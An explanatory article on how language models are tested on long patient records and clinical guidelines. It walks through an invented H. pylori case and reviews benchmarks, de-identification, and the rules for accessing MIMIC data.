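# Testing language models on long clinical records and long medical guidelines

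## What long medical documents are and what it means to test a model on them

A large language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program trained on a very large body of text that writes a reply to the text it is given. Hospitals have begun connecting these models to their patient records, so that a doctor can ask about a patient and get an answer drawn from the notes. Stanford has ChatEHR, Penn Medicine has Chart Hero, and Duke University's health system has Scout, which it opened to more than 8,000 clinicians' accounts in July 2026. In *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026) counted 80,465 tasks by 2,635 Scout users over eleven months. Developers are building similar tools for clinical practice guidelines, in which expert bodies recommend how to diagnose or treat a condition.

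Testing such a tool means giving it a document, asking a question the document can answer, and comparing the reply with an answer that a competent reader has already worked out. Suppose a doctor asks, "Which antibiotics has this patient failed, and what does the guideline advise next?" ("Failed" is clinical shorthand meaning that the patient took the drug and the infection persisted.) The patient in this invented example is a 61-year-old woman with *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium that can cause ulcers. In 2022 she took amoxicillin and clarithromycin with an acid-suppressing drug, but a breath test afterwards was still positive. In spring 2026 a dentist gave her metronidazole, another antibiotic, for an infected tooth. By late 2026 her stomach pain has returned. In her record, this history is scattered over several hundred notes.

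### What a patient record holds

An electronic health record (EHR) is everything a hospital or clinic stores about a patient, including notes, test results, prescriptions, and diagnosis codes. During a hospital stay, doctors write an admission note (the history and physical examination on arrival), a daily progress note, and a discharge summary when the patient leaves. Nurses, therapists, social workers, front-desk staff, and whoever answers the phone also add notes.

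Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia analysed 104 million notes from Penn Medicine in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (2022). They point out that record systems file text by date and author and have no single place for everything about one medical problem. The median note had 62 words, and a phone note added, on average, 42 words that were not already in the record. Information about a single infection is therefore scattered across short entries. The woman's 2022 prescription would be in a clinic note, her breath test among the laboratory results, and the dentist's metronidazole, if it was recorded at all, in a phone note.

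The length of a record depends heavily on the patient. Across Penn's nearly two million patients, the median record was 4,285 words, under nine single-spaced pages. People who come to a hospital tend to have much longer records. Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024), in *Call me Dr Ishmael*, counted the notes available to doctors at emergency visits in a Wisconsin health system. The median rose from 5 notes in 2006 to 359 notes, or 58,662 words, in 2022, when the median for patients then admitted to a general ward was 95,411 words. In nearly one in five visits, the notes were longer than *Moby Dick*. The count excludes laboratory and radiology reports and anything from other hospitals, so the full records are longer.

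Test builders can also choose long records on purpose. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) describes BRIE, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models). Its Stanford sample included only patients with at least 100 notes, and the median was 400 notes per patient, with a range of 102 to 9,319. The records in *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) were shorter, running from 1,420 to 26,739 tokens (a token is roughly a word or a piece of one). A score on patient records is hard to interpret without knowing how long the records were.

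### Why the notes are hard to read

Much of the text in a patient's record is repeated, sometimes many times. Steinkamp and colleagues counted a word as duplicated if it belonged to a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record, and 50.1% of all words met that test. The real share is probably higher, because the method catches only exact repeats. Clinicians have good reason to copy earlier text, since old facts stay true and the newest note is the one colleagues will open.

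Templates also add text to notes. *Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes* describes templates that automatically pull medication lists, vital signs and laboratory results into each daily note. In *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade*, Rule, Bedrick and colleagues (2021) found that clinicians had typed only 29.4% of the text in outpatient notes from 2018. Templates supplied 55.9%, and the rest was copied.

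Most of this repetition can be removed without much loss. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) reports that stripping copied and templated passages from the complete notes of 1,000 Stanford patients removed 47.3% of the characters, an average of 220,167 tokens per patient. In two smaller groups of patients, Gemini 2.5 Pro was about as accurate at extracting clinical facts from the trimmed notes as from the originals.

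Clinicians worry more about copied text that is no longer true. In *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026) checked the copied passages in 173 intensive care notes from 2022 against orders, results and medication records, and found at least one error in 86% of the notes. One note carried forward "No new imaging" from two days before, although the patient had had two X-rays in the past 24 hours. Another note's plan left out ampicillin, although the medication record showed an order for it every four hours. One reviewer checked the notes, all from one unit, so the rate may differ elsewhere. The ampicillin case is relevant to the woman's question because anyone listing her antibiotics from the notes alone could miss a drug she was getting.

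Copying also makes it hard to tell when a finding was made. A 2025 note with the line "breath test positive" might report a new test or repeat the one from 2022, and a single note often mixes findings from that day's visit with earlier ones. If an allergy clinic ruled out the woman's supposed penicillin allergy in 2021 but later notes still carry the old line, the record may contain dozens more copies of the wrong version than of the right one.

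Records can also omit relevant facts. For example, a clinic can store a prescription without recording whether the patient finished the tablets. If the woman stopped taking clarithromycin after three days because of nausea, it is debatable whether the drug failed at all. When the answer depends on a missing fact like this, the model should abstain, which means saying that the document does not contain the answer.

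Models now draft some clinical notes as well as read them, so they can add errors of their own. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) had one model insert an unconfirmed diagnosis, worded as a possibility, into older intensive care records, and had another (Gemma 4 26B) summarise the hospital stay. When the inserted diagnosis was one that often occurs alongside the patient's main illness, it appeared in 24.6% of the summaries, nearly always still as a possibility. That figure is rough, because a clinician who checked a small sample thought only 14 of 24 insertions were truly unsupported.

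### How a guideline is built

Guidelines are tidier than patient records and usually shorter. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (Lewis, Thio and colleagues, 2025) reports an average length of 9,611 words for 300 general guidelines from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), among the best-known publishers. That is about a sixth as long as the median set of notes at a Wisconsin emergency visit, though some NICE guidelines exceed a hundred pages.

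The reader's main task is to find the part of the guideline that applies to the patient. For infections of the lower urinary tract, NICE gives separate antibiotic tables for non-pregnant women, pregnant women, men, and children. In the table for non-pregnant women, nitrofurantoin is a first choice only if kidney function is above a set level, and trimethoprim only if the risk of resistance is low. Second choices apply if symptoms do not improve. If there are signs of a kidney infection, the reader has to use a different guideline.

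A guideline can show the strength of its evidence through a single verb. According to NICE's *UTI (lower)* (2019), a visual summary of the same guideline, "offer" means the benefit is more certain, while "consider" means it is less clear. A model that turns "consider" into "give" has changed the recommendation, even if it gets every drug and dose right.

For the woman with *H. pylori*, the recommended treatment depends on her record. GPnotebook, a reference site for clinicians, summarises the NICE advice: after a failed first course, patients get amoxicillin with either clarithromycin or metronidazole, whichever they have not yet had for this infection. People with previous exposure to both drugs get a different regimen. She is one of them, because a phone note shows she took metronidazole for her tooth. Without that note, the advice would point to metronidazole.

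The answer also depends on whose guideline it is:

- NHS Scotland's *Eradication of Helicobacter Pylori* rules out metronidazole if the patient has had it in the past year for any infection. After earlier use of both drugs it gives amoxicillin with tetracycline or levofloxacin.
- Ireland's health service, in HSE's *Helicobacter pylori treatment guideline*, asks for a different regimen after one failure and a specialist referral after two. A model that wrongly counted the dental metronidazole as a second failure would send the woman for an endoscopy.
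- American advice from 2024, as BMJ Best Practice reports it, prefers a 14-day combination of four drugs for patients who have never had treatment.

Publishers revise medical guidelines. NICE, for example, reviews its urinary guideline when new evidence is likely to change the recommendations. A fair test question therefore has to name the guideline and its edition.

### Getting the documents into the model

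Software splits text into tokens before a model processes it. An ordinary English word averages a little more than one token. Clinical text uses more. Patterson and colleagues report a median of 98,308 tokens for those 58,662 words, or about 1.7 per word, presumably because drug names, abbreviations and figures split into several tokens each. *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026) reports a median of 7.41 tokens for each coded entry, such as a diagnosis or prescription, when it is written out as text.

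The context window is the largest amount of text, in tokens, that a model can take in at once. The models in *The Verbose Context Problem in Medical Records* (2026) had windows from 128,000 to 2 million tokens. Instructions and earlier conversation use some of this space. When the input is too long, earlier parts can drop out without the user noticing, according to *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026). A quarter of the Wisconsin patients admitted to general wards in 2022 had more than 413,185 tokens of notes. That threshold is over twice the 200,000-token window of Claude Haiku 4.5 but well within the 1-million-token window of Claude Opus 4.7, two of the models that Cahoon and colleagues ran on BRIE.

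The simplest approach is full-document input, in which the model gets the whole record or guideline, or as much of it as fits in the context window, but this is expensive. At Duke, the median Scout task cost $1.51 when the user opened the patient's entire history and $0.13 when the user limited it to the past 30 days. Yeh and colleagues report that Duke phased out the entire-history option between May and July 2026 and replaced it with a two-year limit. That limit would exclude the woman's 2022 course.

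The alternative is retrieval, which means searching the documents first and giving the model only the passages found. Lewis and colleagues cut their 300 guidelines into 10,195 passages of a few hundred tokens and searched them in two ways. One search ranked passages by the words they shared with the question, giving rare words more weight. The other converted the question and each passage into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, and picked the closest matches. Combining the two searches ranked the right passage first for 81% of 7,901 test queries and in the top ten for 99.1%.

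Patient notes are harder to search. A word search for "metronidazole" will miss a phone note that has only the brand name, Flagyl. A search by meaning might find that note, but searching for "failed antibiotics" is still difficult when nobody wrote that an antibiotic failed.

### Answering from memory and answering from the page

Language models' best-known results in medicine are on exam questions, where Liu and colleagues describe their accuracy as expert-level. An exam question based on the woman's case might describe a 61-year-old with no allergies who still has *H. pylori* after amoxicillin and clarithromycin and who took metronidazole this year for a dental infection, then ask what she should take next. The person who wrote that question has already read the record, found the phone note, thrown out the false allergy and put the dates in order. The model then needs only medical knowledge,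 which it can supply from its training.

A model cannot work out what this woman took in 2022 from general medical knowledge. It has to find that part of the answer in her record, unless the record was in its training data. Guidelines, however, are widely published, so a model may give the right regimen without using the supplied text, or give the American regimen when the doctor supplied the Irish document. A correct regimen therefore does not show that the model used the supplied guideline.

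Lewis and colleagues compared answers written from memory with answers written using retrieved passages, on 70 questions about NICE guidelines. The guideline text supported about 35% of what OpenAI's o4-mini (2025) wrote from memory and 99.5% of what it wrote when given retrieved passages. The gap probably overstates the difference in medical quality, because sound advice from another source would count as unsupported. But support from the guideline text is the right measure for a doctor who asked what that guideline recommends.

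### What the scorer compares

Each question in such a benchmark needs a reference answer, against which a model's answer is scored. For the woman, with the Scottish guideline supplied, the reference answer might be: "She was given amoxicillin and clarithromycin in 2022, but the infection persisted. There is no record of whether she finished that course. She was given metronidazole in 2026 for a tooth problem, so she has used it before, but it has not failed against *H. pylori*. Her next treatment should be an acid-suppressing drug with amoxicillin and either tetracycline or levofloxacin." This is a cross-encounter question because the evidence comes from more than one visit or admission.

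A reply that leaves out the dental course, which is in the document, contains an omission. A hallucination is a statement the document does not support, such as one that adds a course of levofloxacin she never took. Doctors can mark such replies by hand, but this becomes impractical as the number of replies grows. Cahoon and colleagues tested 38 combinations of model and input method on 508 questions, which produced more than 19,000 replies. So they used a model judge, a language model that scores another model's free-text answers. Theirs checked each answer fact by fact against the reference. The judge must distinguish "has taken metronidazole" from "has failed metronidazole", a one-word difference that could send the woman for an endoscopy under the Irish guideline.

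## What existing tests cover and what they leave out

Building a medical test from scratch requires private records and clinicians' time, so it makes sense to look for an existing one first. People who build these tests usually report that few exist. *MedOdyssey* (Fan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) called benchmarks with long medical texts "still rare". *Synthetic Hospital* (Park, Chen and Dettmers, September 2026) reported a scarcity of realistic longitudinal benchmarks, which follow a patient over months or years.

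Both papers introduce a new benchmark, so their writers had a reason to stress the gap. Park and colleagues compare theirs with 16 earlier benchmarks, not including MedOdyssey. Other long medical tests include *LongHealth* (Adams, Busch and colleagues, 2025), which has questions about fictional patients; EHRNoteQA (2024), which uses real discharge summaries; and *MedLoCoMo* (2026), which turns real hospital admissions into long conversations between doctor and patient. In summer 2026, Wisedocs' *Benchmarking LLMs For Medical Document Work* introduced the Medical Long Context Reasoning benchmark (MLCR), which has synthetic cases modelled on insurance claims.

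| Benchmark | What the model reads | Length and size | Text | Answers | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongHealth | One patient's documents, sometimes mixed with other patients' | 5,090 to 6,754 words per patient; 20 patients, 400 questions | Fictional | Multiple choice | Open |
| MedOdyssey | Medical books, guidelines, term lists, tables and patient cases | 4,000 to 200,000 tokens; ten datasets | Mostly real, with planted facts in some datasets | Short answers, matched exactly | Open |
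| EHRNoteQA | A patient's discharge summaries | Typically shorter than MLCR's cases | Real | Multiple choice and free text | Restricted |
| MedLoCoMo | Conversations that a model wrote from hospital records | 74,512 tokens on average; 100 patients | Synthetic, based on real records | Up to ten words | Open |
| MLCR | 50 to 150 medical summaries per case | 25,000 to 64,000 tokens; 10 patients, over 100 open questions and 60 private ones | Synthetic | Free text | Cases and easier questions open, hardest questions private |
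| Synthetic Hospital | Records of about four encounters per patient | 1,268 patients, 12,014 task items | Synthetic | Diagnosis lists, summaries, ranked passages | Open, apart from some answers |

Several tests now use long medical texts, and the table does not list them all. MedAlign and BRIE use real records, and ClinTraceBench and LongMedBench also cover long patient histories.

Finding a suitable test is harder. *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (2025) describes a search for one with documents well over 8,000 tokens long, content about specific patients, and question-and-answer pairs from experts. The study excluded LongHealth because its data are synthetic and MedOdyssey because non-experts had compiled it. Teams with other needs would exclude different tests. For example, a team without permission to use hospital data couldn't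 use EHRNoteQA, and LongHealth wouldn't suit a team that wanted free-text answers.

### LongHealth

LongHealth has 400 multiple-choice questions about 20 invented patients with various diseases. The questions test information extraction, negation and sorting. For the woman with *H. pylori*, an extraction question might ask for the result of her 2022 breath test, and a negation question might ask which of four antibiotics she has never taken. Sorting questions are about the order of events, such as whether she took metronidazole before or after clarithromycin.

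*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 30 open medical benchmarks that includes LongHealth, describes three tasks that use LongHealth's questions. In Task 1, the model gets the patient's documents, which contain the answer. The test repeats each question five times with the documents in a different order, so that a model cannot do well just because the relevant page came first. Task 2 adds documents from unrelated patients. Task 3 removes the patient's own documents and adds the option "Cannot be answered", which is the right choice.

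Task 3 tests whether a model declines to answer when the notes it needs are missing but other notes contain a plausible wrong answer. If the woman's notes were missing and another patient's notes mentioned levofloxacin, a model that confused the two patients might report that she had taken it.

Adams and colleagues tested eleven open models and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Two models from 2025, Mistral Small 24B (version 2501) and Llama 4 Scout, had the highest accuracy and did best at finding information that was there. Every model struggled when the information was missing. Adams and colleagues concluded that none was accurate enough for reliable clinical use.

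Newer models find LongHealth fairly easy, at least when the record contains the answer. Medmarks, from May 2026, covers 61 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which both now have successors. Average accuracy was 82.9% on Task 1 and 80.2% on Task 2, among the highest averages in the Medmarks collection. Larger open models, with more than 40 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), reached 87%, while smaller ones, with fewer than 7 billion, scored between 57% and 70%. At 87% accuracy, a model still gets about one answer in eight wrong, on records of ten to fourteen pages. These averages also don't show whether newer models have improved on Task 3, where the original ones failed.

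The multiple-choice format probably also inflates models' scores. A doctor who asks which antibiotics have failed does not supply four possible answers. When Warner and colleagues shuffled the options in Medbullets, a set of exam-style questions, and added one more wrong answer, some models' scores fell sharply, and smaller models' scores fell most. An extra wrong option should not have changed the answer of a model that could reliably identify the right one.

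A LongHealth case is longer than the median patient record at Penn Medicine (4,285 words), so its length reasonably represents an ordinary patient's record. But it is only about a tenth as long as the median set of notes at a Wisconsin emergency visit in 2022. At the Wisconsin rate of 1.7 tokens per word, the longest case is about 11,500 tokens, less than a tenth of a 128,000-token context window. Cases of this length were demanding for the models of LongHealth's time, some of which had windows of only 16,000 tokens, but they no longer strain a model's capacity.

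### MedOdyssey

Privacy and copyright often restrict the use of medical text, so Fan and colleagues collected text they were free to use instead of inventing patients. They gathered 30 volumes of the *Compendium of Materia Medica*, a classic Chinese work on medicinal substances, three English clinical guidelines, lists of standard medical terms, 100 tables from the MSD Manual's website, and 500 cases from a Chinese medical forum. From these they built ten datasets, four in English and six in Chinese, at seven lengths from 4,000 to 200,000 tokens.

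Two of the datasets are "needle in a haystack" tests. The tester plants a short fact (the needle) in a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and asks the model about it. Fan and colleagues wrote 20 needles, ten from recent articles in *The Lancet* and real conversations between doctors and patients, and ten from the latest plot of the video game *Honkai: Star Rail*. They chose new material to avoid contamination, in which a model can answer from memory because the test material was in its training data. They placed each needle at five depths, from the beginning of the text to the end.

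In MedOdyssey, Fan and colleagues also gave every model the same text by setting each length in characters rather than tokens. Models split text into tokens differently, so if a tester cuts a document at 128,000 tokens, one model may receive pages that another does not. The difference is large in Chinese, where GPT-4 used about 1.4 tokens per character on the needle test and Moonshot-v1 used about 0.9.

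These results come from older models, but they show what this kind of test can and cannot detect. GPT-4o (May 2024) answered 498 of 600 needle questions correctly in English and 550 of 600 in Chinese. Its English score barely changed with length, from 81 out of 100 at 4,000 tokens to 80 at 128,000. Claude 3 Haiku's score (March 2024) fell from 35 to 2 over the same range. Some of the low scores reflect formatting, because answers had to match the expected text exactly and most of the open models failed to produce the required format.

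In a dataset about counting penguins, Fan and colleagues scattered a character's counts through a long text and asked the model to list them in order. When the counts simply increased, GPT-4o got five of seven right in English. In another version, the text corrects some of the earlier counts, and the ten models gave only one right answer in total, from GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024). Patient records also contain corrections. The woman's notes list a penicillin allergy that a clinic later ruled out, and a model that cannot handle a corrected count may well report the allergy as current.

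The medical datasets were harder for GPT-4o than the needle-in-a-haystack tests. It got 71% on questions about patient cases, such as what an imaging study found, and 42% in English on matching an informal medical phrase to its standard term. Scores on these tasks generally fell as the input grew longer. The case questions are the closest in MedOdyssey to what a doctor would ask. But they draw on 500 forum cases, so the long input is presumably many short cases joined together. They would then test whether a model can find the right patient among many, not whether it can follow one patient through years of notes.

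A planted fact is also easier to find than most facts in a record. A line about a video game stands out in a book of herbal remedies, whereas the phone note about the woman's metronidazole looks like hundreds of other phone notes. A model that fails a needle test is unlikely to perform well on a real record, but passing the test is weak evidence that it will.

### EHRNoteQA, TIMER and the cost of real records

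EHRNoteQA draws on MIMIC-IV, a set of de-identified hospital records open only to researchers who complete training and sign a data use agreement. Its questions, which clinicians reviewed, are about the discharge summaries from a patient's hospital stays and come in multiple-choice and free-text versions. Wisedocs describes EHRNoteQA as perhaps the clearest direct precursor of MLCR.

Discharge summaries are real clinical writing, but a doctor has already condensed each stay into a few pages, removing most of the repetition, phone notes and stray prescriptions. The woman with *H. pylori* was never in hospital for her infection, so she would have no discharge summary about it. *MedLoCoMo* similarly criticizes EHRNoteQA for mainly covering single notes or limited sets of notes and not testing questions whose evidence spans many admissions.

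TIMER (2025) comes closer on that point. Park and colleagues list it among benchmarks that use de-identified real records and follow patients over time. In their comparison, it partly covers summarising a record, but not finding evidence in one or listing the patient's medical problems. Access to its data is restricted, as it is for all five real-record benchmarks in that group. These include MedAlign, for which clinicians wrote the instructions.

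Warner and colleagues limited Medmarks to open data so that anyone could repeat their results. This ruled out EHRNoteQA, which has restricted access, so their recent scores for dozens of models on long patient documents all come from LongHealth, whose patients are fictional. MedHELM, an earlier collection, included many private datasets, and outsiders can freely run fewer than half of its benchmarks.

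Park and colleagues' second objection to real records is that the reference answer can only reflect what somebody wrote down. If the woman did stop her clarithromycin early, a reference answer based on her notes might still call the treatment a failure, and a model that correctly questioned this would lose a point. A test builder who invents a patient also decides what happened to them, so the reference answer can reflect the truth even when the record doesn't. But invented records are less realistic, so the better choice depends on what the test is for. Knowing what really happened matters more for testing diagnosis than for checking whether a model reports what a record contains.

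### Harder questions about synthetic records

MLCR shows that a synthetic record can still be difficult. Wisedocs wrote it with insurance reviewers in mind, who must reconstruct what happened to a claimant over up to 150 visits. The easiest questions ask for a single labelled fact, such as the date of an injury. Harder ones ask where the patient's own doctor and an independent examiner disagree, or for the longest gap in treatment, which requires calculating the interval between every pair of consecutive visits. Some prompts combine a question the record can answer with an unanswerable one, so the model has to answer one and abstain on the other.

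Wisedocs published the cases and the easier questions but kept the hardest questions private to limit contamination. According to Wisedocs' *MLCR v1.1*, from August 2026, the independent tester Artificial Analysis runs 60 private questions three times each. A reply passes only if it is complete and does not contradict the record.

On Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* leaderboard in late November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest pass rate, 43.9%, followed by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 41.7% each. Each model answered 60 questions three times, so the lead was four replies out of 180, too small a difference to judge with much confidence which model is better.

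Omissions seem to be a bigger problem than false statements. The best accuracy score was 98.9%, from GPT-6.2 Sol, while the best completeness score was 64.8%, from Claude Sonnet 5.5. To count as complete, a reply must include every step of reasoning in the reference answer, with evidence at a similar level of detail, so some replies marked incomplete might satisfy a busy reader. But a reply with no errors can still leave out the dental course of metronidazole, and that omission matters as much as a mistake for the woman's treatment.

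MLCR has longer records than LongHealth, but it also has harder questions, free-text answers and stricter scoring, so comparing this 43.9% with the 87% on LongHealth does not isolate the effect of length. Wisedocs' own experiments suggest that length is not the main cause of the gap. Mixing irrelevant medical and insurance forms into the cases lowered accuracy only slightly, and in an extended experiment with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the shortest cases had the lowest accuracy.

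MLCR covers only ten patients, and its cases consist of medical summaries instead of the original notes. The summaries presumably contain little of the copied and outdated text that makes real records difficult to work with. Wisedocs says it plans to include more realistic documents.

### What is still missing

None of the six benchmarks in the table makes a real patient's complete notes publicly available for download. MedLoCoMo comes closest because it starts from real admissions, but a language model has rewritten them as dialogue. Very long records are also scarce. MedLoCoMo's longest timeline is 156,528 tokens, while a quarter of the Wisconsin ward patients had notes well over twice as long. BRIE's Stanford records are a better match for patients like these.

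Existing tests cover guidelines less well than records. MedOdyssey is the only benchmark in the table that gives the model guideline text, and it uses that text as filler. Its three English guidelines, from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an American publisher of cancer guidelines, surround the planted facts and penguin counts that the model has to find. A model could get full marks on those tasks without understanding any of the treatment recommendations.

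Other tests take their questions from official guidance but don't show it to the model. Medmarks includes one of these, PubHealthBench, which has 8,850 multiple-choice questions from 687 British government documents on public health. A language model drafted the questions from passages in the documents, and people checked a sample of 760. The model under test sees only the question and seven possible answers, so it has to rely on memory. In the free-text version, the model that judges the answer receives six passages to help it do so, but the model under test still receives none.

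Models average 83.1% on the multiple-choice questions, which suggests that they have learned a good deal of British public health advice. But a doctor in Glasgow needs to know whether a model will follow the Scottish *H. pylori* guideline it has been given or use American advice from its training, and the questions don't test this. Lewis and colleagues' test on NICE guidelines comes closer, because the models received guideline text. However, a search had already picked out the passages, so the models did not have to find the relevant part of a whole guideline.

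CPGBench and MedGUIDE also cover guidelines. The first thing to check in any such test is whether the model receives the whole guideline, selected passages or only a question.

No benchmark in the table combines a long patient record with a long guideline, although the woman's doctor needs both. Testing the two separately would miss some of the most important errors. For example, a model could read her record and the Irish guideline correctly, each on its own, but wrongly count the dental metronidazole as a second failure when applying the guideline to her record.

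The median set of Wisconsin emergency notes and an average NICE guideline total about 115,000 tokens, so both fit easily in a 200,000-token window. The obstacle to building a test is more likely to be finding a record and a guideline that the test builder is allowed to share, and a clinician with time to read both.

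## Obtaining patient records: restricted data and synthetic patients

A team that needs long patient records for a test has four main options. It can use its own hospital's records, apply for restricted ("credentialed") data such as MIMIC-IV, have a model rewrite real records as dialogues, or invent the patients. The choice affects which models the team can test and who else can use the test.

| Source of records | Example | Main advantage | Main drawback |
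|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital's own records | BRIE | Recent, and as messy as the records doctors really use | Outsiders cannot see them without a special release |
| Credentialed data | EHRNoteQA | Real notes that any approved researcher can get | Limits on commercial models and on publishing |
| Real records rewritten as dialogues | MedLoCoMo | Real medical histories in a form that is easier to share | Rewriting removes the mess and can add errors |
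| Invented patients | Synthetic Hospital, LongHealth | No real patient's privacy is at risk, and the builder knows what happened | Records may be too tidy |

### Using a hospital's own records

A hospital's own records are the most realistic option. If the woman with *H. pylori* were a patient there, the team would have her clinic notes, the phone note about metronidazole, and every outdated mention of her penicillin allergy.

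Hospital teams can also test closed models, which run only on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls. Cahoon and colleagues drew BRIE's questions from 63,878 notes about 68 Stanford patients. They tested nine models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, all on systems secure enough for protected health information.

A hospital team can use new patient records to replace a test whose questions may have leaked into models' training data. Cahoon and colleagues used their software to generate 1,000 new questions about 100 patients admitted in 2026, two years after the latest admissions in the original set. Qwen 3.5 27B found 70% of the reference facts in the new set and 73% in the original, so the new questions were about as hard. Clinicians had checked the original questions but not the new ones.

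Sharing such a test is harder. Cahoon and colleagues plan to release BRIE's notes through Redivis, a secure data portal. The notes will then be credentialed data for everyone outside Stanford, who will have to sign an agreement and complete ethics training to get them.

### Removing patients' identities

Before notes leave a hospital, someone usually has to de-identify them. HIPAA, the American health privacy law, allows two methods. Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifiers, including names, dates and record numbers. Under Expert Determination, a qualified person certifies that the risk of re-identification is acceptably low. According to *A survey of automatic de-identification of longitudinal clinical narratives* (2018), Safe Harbor carries less legal risk because the law sets the standard, but it can remove details that researchers need.

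Dates are often the most important of those details for a test on long records. The Scottish guideline rules out metronidazole for anyone who has had it in the past year. If de-identification deletes the date of the dentist's prescription, nobody can tell whether that rule applies to the woman. One solution is to shift all of a patient's dates by the same amount, which hides the real dates but keeps the intervals.

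Software can also remove too much. MIMIC-IV, the hospital dataset behind EHRNoteQA and MedLoCoMo, replaces identifiers in its notes with blanks. Park and colleagues print an excerpt from one note in which blanks replace what were apparently two pain scores, which identify nobody. Stanford used a method called "hiding in plain sight", which replaces each identifier with a realistic fake. The notes stay readable, and a real name that the software misses is hard to tell from the fake ones around it.

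Software that removes names from patient records misses some of them. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a model that found only 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes, while dictionary lookup tools found 97%. The model had been trained on a different set of notes, so a hospital should test such a tool on its own notes before using it.

Identifiers that only local people recognise are especially easy to miss. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, tested software on 100 notes from children with cancer at Texas Children's Hospital. Claude Sonnet 4.6 removed 96.0% of the identifiers that human annotators had marked. Stanford's TiDE, a purpose-built system, removed 75.9%, although it normally does better because it also receives a list of each patient's real identifiers. The identifiers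 Claude missed included the hospital's initials (TCH) and building names. When the instructions described these kinds of identifiers, Claude caught 48 of the 61 local identifiers it had first missed.

The human annotators also missed some identifying items. The models removed 414 items that the annotators had not marked, and an expert who reviewed 49 of them confirmed that all were identifying. Those 49 came from the ten notes where models and annotators disagreed most, so the share of identifying items among the rest may be lower.

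A hospital's initials can help identify a patient when combined with a rare diagnosis and a date. Palacios and colleagues cite a study of Washington State hospital data without names or addresses, in which researchers matched 35 of 81 patients named in news reports to their records. The long records most useful for these tests are probably even riskier to share, because each extra visit adds details that could single out the patient.

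### Getting access to MIMIC

Researchers without a hospital's records often turn to MIMIC. They get it through PhysioNet, a website for sharing medical research data. The steps, according to PhysioNet and MIMIC's own instructions, are:

1. Create a PhysioNet account and apply for credentialing, which means giving information about yourself and your research. Students and postdoctoral researchers must name their supervisor as a reference.
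2. Complete an online course called "Data or Specimens Only Research". The course is free for people who select MIT as their affiliation, and PhysioNet tells researchers at other universities to do so.
3. Wait for PhysioNet to approve both, which typically takes one to two weeks.
4. Sign the data use agreement for the dataset, then download the files or work with them through a cloud service.

None of this is difficult for a university researcher, and there is no fee. The PhysioNet licence (2026) is more restrictive. Users may not try to identify any person or institution in the data or share their access with anyone, and they may use the data only for lawful scientific research. They must report anything they find that could identify a patient. They also agree to put the code behind any publication in an open repository, and their obligations continue after the agreement ends.

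The ban on sharing applies even to close colleagues. Each team member needs individual approval, and a lecturer cannot share the notes with a class.

### Sending MIMIC notes to a language model

Testing a closed model means sending the notes to a company's servers, which is a problem when the data use agreement forbids sharing them. PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) prohibited researchers from sending data to ChatGPT or directly to OpenAI, but suggested alternatives: Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service with human review switched off, Amazon Bedrock, Google's Gemini through its Vertex AI platform, and Anthropic's Claude.

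PhysioNet took a more cautious position on 24 September 2025 in *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025). It repeated that researchers may not share the data with third parties, including by sending it through an API (a connection that lets one program use another company's service). It also said that outside services must not retain any MIMIC data, and it strongly recommended local models, which run on the researcher's own machines. PhysioNet no longer endorses any platform.

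The notice still advises researchers who use cloud services to verify that the service does not keep the data, train models on it, or allow humans to review it. PhysioNet warns that even a service advertising "zero data retention" may not meet these conditions because of its logging or caching. Researchers who cannot verify how a service handles data should not use that service.

These instructions are hard to reconcile. Read strictly, the ban on APIs rules out every closed model, but then the advice on choosing a cloud service would be pointless. PhysioNet's FAQ suggests a looser reading, under which researchers can use local models without restriction, while "there are limitations" on API services. In practice, researchers have to judge a company's data handling from the outside and are responsible if they judge wrongly.

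Testing only models that can be downloaded is the safe choice, but it would leave out some of the models hospitals most want to know about because, as *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* notes, the strongest general models are hosted services. If a team finds an acceptable contract for a closed model, other teams need a similar contract to repeat the result.

The same problem affects scoring, because both the reply about a MIMIC patient and the reference answer contain facts from that patient's notes. A team that tests a local model but sends the model's replies to a closed model for scoring is still sending patient information to a company.

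Some contracts offer the necessary protections. Palacios and colleagues ran their models through Amazon Bedrock under a HIPAA agreement that barred the service from keeping the notes or training on them. The notes came from their own hospital, so they did not need PhysioNet's permission. EHRNoteQA used MIMIC and drafted its questions with GPT-4 on a version of Azure that complied with HIPAA, according to PhysioNet. That was before the 2025 notice, and a team doing the same today would also have to check what data the service keeps, because a service that complies with HIPAA may still keep some.

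### Publishing a test built from MIMIC

A finished test may contain as much patient information as the notes it was built from. PhysioNet advises treating any derived dataset as sensitive and, if sharing it, doing so on PhysioNet under the original agreement (*Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC*, 2024). EHRNoteQA is shared this way. Any credentialed researcher can access its 962 questions, but someone who just wants to see what the test looks like has to complete the whole application.

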